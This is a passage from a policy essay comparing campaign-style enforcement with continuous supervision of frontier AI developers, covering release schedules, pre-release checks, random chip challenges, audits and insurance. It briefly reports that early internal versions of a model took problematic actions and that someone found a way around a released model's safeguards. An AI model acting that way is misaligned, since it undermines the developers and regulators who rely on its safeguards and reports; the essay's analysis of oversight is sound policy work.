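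Continuous inspection also makes regulatory capture more likely, especially if the regulator needs the companies' help to understand their models. This risk is a reason to rotate inspectors, as the NRC does, but not to stop inspecting for eight months.

The number of companies could grow. Belfield assumes that progress will keep depending on ever more computing power, and accepts that his proposals would make much less sense if better algorithms could replace it. If 200 companies could train dangerous models cheaply, the staffing argument for campaigns would largely apply again.

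### No meter for safety

A coal plant's monitor measures sulphur dioxide in milligrams per cubic metre, and an inspector can compare the reading with the limit. But the Institute for Security and Technology points out that experts have no agreed way to measure loss of control over AI, or even a model's ability to help with cyber, chemical or biological attacks. Without an agreed measure, two competent teams can test the same model and reach different conclusions.

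A team that visits for only a month will probably check what is quick to check, such as labels and registration numbers. Inspectors who stay can learn which tests the company trusts, which results worried its engineers and what managers did about them. AI safety can't be measured as directly as a factory's emissions, which is another reason to prefer continuous inspection. It is a weaker reason, though, because the lack of a direct measure also makes a lenient inspector harder to catch. In Gujarat, officials could check an auditor's report by remeasuring the plant's emissions. An AI regulator would have to ask a second team to repeat some evaluations without seeing the first team's results.

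Air monitors showed that pollution had returned near Chinese power plants. No comparable record exists for AI safety, so the effects of a campaign could fade just as fast without anyone noticing.

### Thirteen releases in a year

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes enough dates to show how campaign and continuous enforcement would each fit a frontier developer's schedule. Its *Release notes* (2026) list 11 model launches between 6 December 2025 and 5 December 2026. They omit Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes, and the November release in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

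Opus, Sonnet and Haiku are models of decreasing size and price. Fable and Mythos are two versions of a single, more powerful model. Fable has strong safeguards and is open to everyone, while Mythos is for approved organisations. The table counts each Fable and Mythos pair as one release. Its campaign dates, 30 April to the end of August, are those of the CAC's 2026 campaign, and its yearly inspection on 5 December is hypothetical.

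| Release in 2026 | Model | During the campaign? | Days until the yearly inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February | Opus 4.6 | No | 303 |
| 17 February | Sonnet 4.6 | No | 291 |
| 7 April | Mythos Preview | No | 242 |
| 16 April | Opus 4.7 | No | 233 |
| 28 May | Opus 4.8 | Yes | 191 |
| 9 June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Yes | 179 |
| 30 June | Sonnet 5 | Yes | 158 |
| 24 July | Opus 5 | Yes | 134 |
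| 1 September | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | No | 95 |
| 22 September | Opus 5.5 | No | 74 |
| 28 September | Sonnet 5.5 | No | 68 |
| 7 October | Haiku 5.5 | No | 59 |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | No | 26 |

Only four of the 13 releases fall within the campaign. Officials could also have examined the four earlier models once the campaign began, but by then customers had been using some of them for months. A four-month campaign could have covered at most seven releases, if it ran from early June to early October. One from December to March would have covered only two.

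The yearly inspection does no better. Nine of the 13 models came out more than three months before it, and the average gap between release and inspection was about five months. Opus 4.6, 4.7, 4.8 and 5 were each Anthropic's newest Opus for ten weeks or less, so the inspector would spend much of the visit on models that customers were already moving away from.

A check before every release would cover all 13 models, provided the law defines "release" broadly. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners because it thought the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws made a general release too risky. A rule limited to general releases would have applied to the other 12 models but not to Mythos Preview.

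Even a broad rule would have come late for Mythos Preview. Anthropic's staff began using an early version on 24 February, six weeks before the company published the system card. Anthropic had first set aside 24 hours for an internal review, a step it had never taken before, to make sure the model would not damage the company's systems. The card reports that early internal versions took some problematic actions, and that using the model internally revealed faults in the company's safety processes. Most of the published test results come from the final version, so they are weaker evidence about the version staff had been using. An inspector would have had to be there in February to prevent an accident inside the company.

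Rapid change therefore favours supervisors who stay in contact with the developer all year and time their checks by what the developer is about to do, rather than by fixed dates, as in a spring campaign or a December inspection.

### Harm that outlasts the campaign

If a plant runs its scrubber for four months a year, its neighbours breathe cleaner air for those months, and nothing the plant does later takes that benefit away. A dangerous model is different because it continues to exist. If a developer publishes a model's weights in March, people can copy them, and a crackdown in May won't recover the copies. It also won't recover weights stolen while enforcement was lax.

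The developer also chooses its release dates. Suppose one of its 13 models would fail a test for weapons risks. If the release dates were unrelated to the campaign, a campaign that covered four releases would have about a 31% chance of including that model. A developer that knows both the campaign's dates and the model's fault can delay the release by a few weeks and reduce that chance to nearly zero. Complying for part of the year is then worth very little, even if the campaign's published totals look good.

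A company that runs a model on its own computers can reverse a release by switching the model off, so finding a fault quickly after release still helps. But the risk of irreversible harm is a strong argument for checking before the dangerous step. Routine inspections after that step are only somewhat better than a campaign at preventing such harm.

### Speed against stability

Campaigns have an advantage in a fast-moving industry because officials can redirect them within weeks, as the CAC did between the two phases of its 2026 campaign. A standing inspectorate might keep using last year's checklist, with staff spending months reading documents about chatbots while developers release agents able to break into other companies' systems. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* similarly argues that policymaking in general "was built for a slower world".

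US officials showed in June 2026 how fast they can act. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June. On 12 June the government ordered it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company switched both models off for all customers to comply. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls the order unprecedented. Anthropic began restoring access on 1 July. Fortune (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had spent the previous two weeks working with the company on Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

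According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that somebody had found a way around Fable's safeguards. It said the method had exposed only a few minor flaws, which were already known and which other public models could also find. Anthropic had a commercial reason to play the problem down, and the government may have known more than it told the company. At launch, Anthropic had warned that without safeguards, people could use Fable's hacking ability to cause serious damage.

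The episode supports campaigns less than it first appears to. Officials could act within days because they had a legal power and were willing to use it. They did not need a long lax period beforehand. A permanent regulator could use the same power just as quickly and would probably know the model better.

The order also shows that acting quickly can discourage safety testing. Before the launch, Anthropic had worked with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers, who together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards. If a developer can lose its product as easily after thorough testing as after none, it has less reason to test. China's blunt factory closures weakened the incentive to comply in the same way.

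Developers also need rules to last long enough for their spending on compliance to pay off. A regulator that rewrites its rules and makes a new testing system obsolete removes the incentive to buy such systems, just as it would by giving up inspections.

OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) asks for a "durable" federal framework that can evolve with the technology. A framework can do both if the law fixes the duties, procedure and penalties and lets the regulator update the tests. For example, a duty to test whether models can help with cyberattacks could stay in force for ten years while the test problems changed every month. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) proposes a similar approach for Britain, with a flexible, principles-based regulator for the most advanced AI.

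Principles can be too vague, as the CAC's ban on "insufficient" filters was. A regulator can reduce that problem by publishing the standard a model has to meet and giving notice before raising it, except in an emergency. Christoph explains that in the EU, a developer under investigation can offer specific commitments to reduce a systemic risk, and the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter. This is quicker than writing a new rule and gives the developer a clear target, but commitments negotiated in private may be lenient.

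On balance, the need to act quickly is a good reason to give a standing regulator emergency powers and control over its own tests, but not to replace it with campaigns.

### Hybrid designs

Several proposals combine parts of both styles. The table gives a rough judgement of how each copes with the four differences.

| Design | Few developers | No agreed meter | Rapid change | Irreversible harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
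| Check triggered by capability | Affordable | Weak, because officials need a measure to know when to check | Good, because checks follow new models | Good if the check comes early and officials can block the model |
| Check triggered by an incident | Affordable | Fair, because people can see the event but may dispute whether it counts | Good | Poor, because the harm comes first |
| Steady supervision with surprise sweeps | Affordable | Fair, because supervisors get to know the company | Good if sweeps are frequent | Fair, because sweeps can find hidden work but cannot undo a release |
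| Private audit | Auditors depend on a few clients | Fair | Good only if the audit never stops | Depends on who must act on the findings |
| Insurance | Too few customers to spread the risk well | Weak, because insurers must guess the price | Fair | Poor at repairing harm, better at preventing it |

### Checks triggered by capability or incident

Both leading American developers asked Congress in 2026 to require checks on their most powerful models. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) calls for developers to test for catastrophic risks, use outside evaluators, and keep disclosing results and incidents. Quartz (2026) reports that the plan covers models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations and would let the government block or delay a dangerous release. According to The Decoder, the tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research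 that could speed up the other three.

Under OpenAI's blueprint, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body, would evaluate models before release. But CAISI could not block a model, and the developer could release it once a deadline had passed. The Institute for Security and Technology concludes that the check would bind developers only as far as CAISI had the capacity to keep up.

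That could be a serious weakness. If five developers each released 13 models a year, CAISI would have 65 to evaluate. If it could finish only 20 before release, the other 45 would be released without a completed evaluation. At 30 days per evaluation, CAISI would need at least six teams working all year to cover every model. With six people per team, that would take 36 people, as many as in the EU's whole evaluation unit.

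A capability trigger reduces the load. Judging by Anthropic's own descriptions, about five of its 13 releases moved the company's frontier forward: Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview, Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2. The other eight were mostly cheaper or smaller models, but some of these still matter. Opus 5.5 matches Fable 5.1 on most work, so a trigger based only on new records would exclude a model that makes almost the same ability available to more people.

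Triggers based on computing power are easier to apply than capability triggers, because a developer knows before training starts how much computing power it will use. But these triggers don't measure safeguards, which are the main difference between Fable and Mythos. A regulator would have to check the safeguards again whenever the developer changed them, even without new training.

The US government already has a voluntary version of the capability check. Under an executive order of June 2026, developers can give officials early access to a "covered frontier model". Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* calls this a middle ground because companies may decline. BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) says officials get up to 30 days of access before the developer gives the model to other trusted partners.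 A draft in May had allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14. If the order had applied to Mythos Preview, 30 days of access before 7 April would have begun on 8 March, 12 days after staff started using the model. A 90-day period would have begun in January, before staff started using it.

Incident triggers need less measurement, since outsiders can confirm a break-in at another company. But somebody has to define a reportable incident. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that, four years after Congress passed a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, the US still had no settled definition of a "critical" incident. Checks after an accident can also only supplement checks before release.

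### Steady supervision with surprise sweeps

Belfield's plan comes closest to combining continuous supervision with surprise. Developers would notify the government before a large training run and assess its risks, and data centres would send regular usage reports. Auditors would also send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to respond in time may be running an unreported training run. Inspectors could eventually visit the data centres to compare the chips with the reports.

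Random checks work well here because there are so many chips, even though there are few companies. If a developer secretly used 5% of its chips for an unreported run, a challenge to 100 random chips would hit at least one of them with a probability of

1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 99.4%.

A silent chip might just be faulty, so auditors would have to follow up. The method also finds hidden training but doesn't show whether the resulting model is safe.

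Belfield assumed in 2024 that each leading company would carry out only one or two frontier training runs a year. That is consistent with thirteen releases, since a developer can build several models from one large run. But with that many releases, supervisors who checked only the training would miss most of what customers receive.

Surprise sweeps of released models have to be frequent enough to test each model before it is replaced. If officials have a 10% chance of testing a given model in any week, a model that stays current for ten weeks has a 35% chance (0.9^10) of never being tested in that time. To get that below 5%, officials would need about a 26% chance each week. A regulator could manage that for five developers, especially by using ordinary customer accounts, but not for thousands of app makers.

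### Private auditors and insurers

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes outside audits at four levels of assurance. A second-level audit takes months, and auditors read internal documents, interview staff and get partial access to the model. The third level is a multi-year commitment in which auditors have full access and may examine any area of concern. At the fourth level, auditors continuously verify the company's claims and look for active deception.

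Rapid change makes the lower levels less useful. If auditors had begun a three-month review of Anthropic's models on 1 June 2026, the company would have released three more before they finished. The upper levels avoid this problem, but they amount to continuous inspection by private staff. An audit firm would have only about five possible clients and could hardly afford to lose one, so it would need something like Gujarat's reforms to stay honest. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that, for so few companies, government assessors might be faster and more independent than a new private industry.

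Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance, by putting a price on risk, can help most with catastrophes, where a developer might cause far more damage than it could pay for. Suppose a company worth $100 billion has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. A safeguard that halves the chance is worth $500 million a year to society but only $50 million to the company, which can lose no more than it owns, so the company will not pay $200 million a year for it. An insurer that covered $500 billion of the damage would expect to save $250 million a year from the safeguard, so it could offer a discount large enough to make the company buy it. This works only if the insurer could pay out $500 billion, which few could.

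Trout also acknowledges that insurers have sometimes charged too little in order to win customers, or encouraged them to tick boxes and hide information. He wants a law that requires cover only for catastrophic risks, bars developers from insuring themselves through a company they own, and encourages a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its customers. In a mutual, each developer would help pay for its rivals' accidents and so have a reason to watch them, although five members could also agree to be lenient with one another. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which did not fund the research but would presumably gain business from such a law.

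Insurers would struggle to price AI risk because they can't measure it directly and have almost no past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a premium. A payout also can't reverse a catastrophe. Insurers could help most by inspecting developers beforehand and refusing to cover those with poor safeguards, but a refusal would stop a release only if the law required developers to have insurance.
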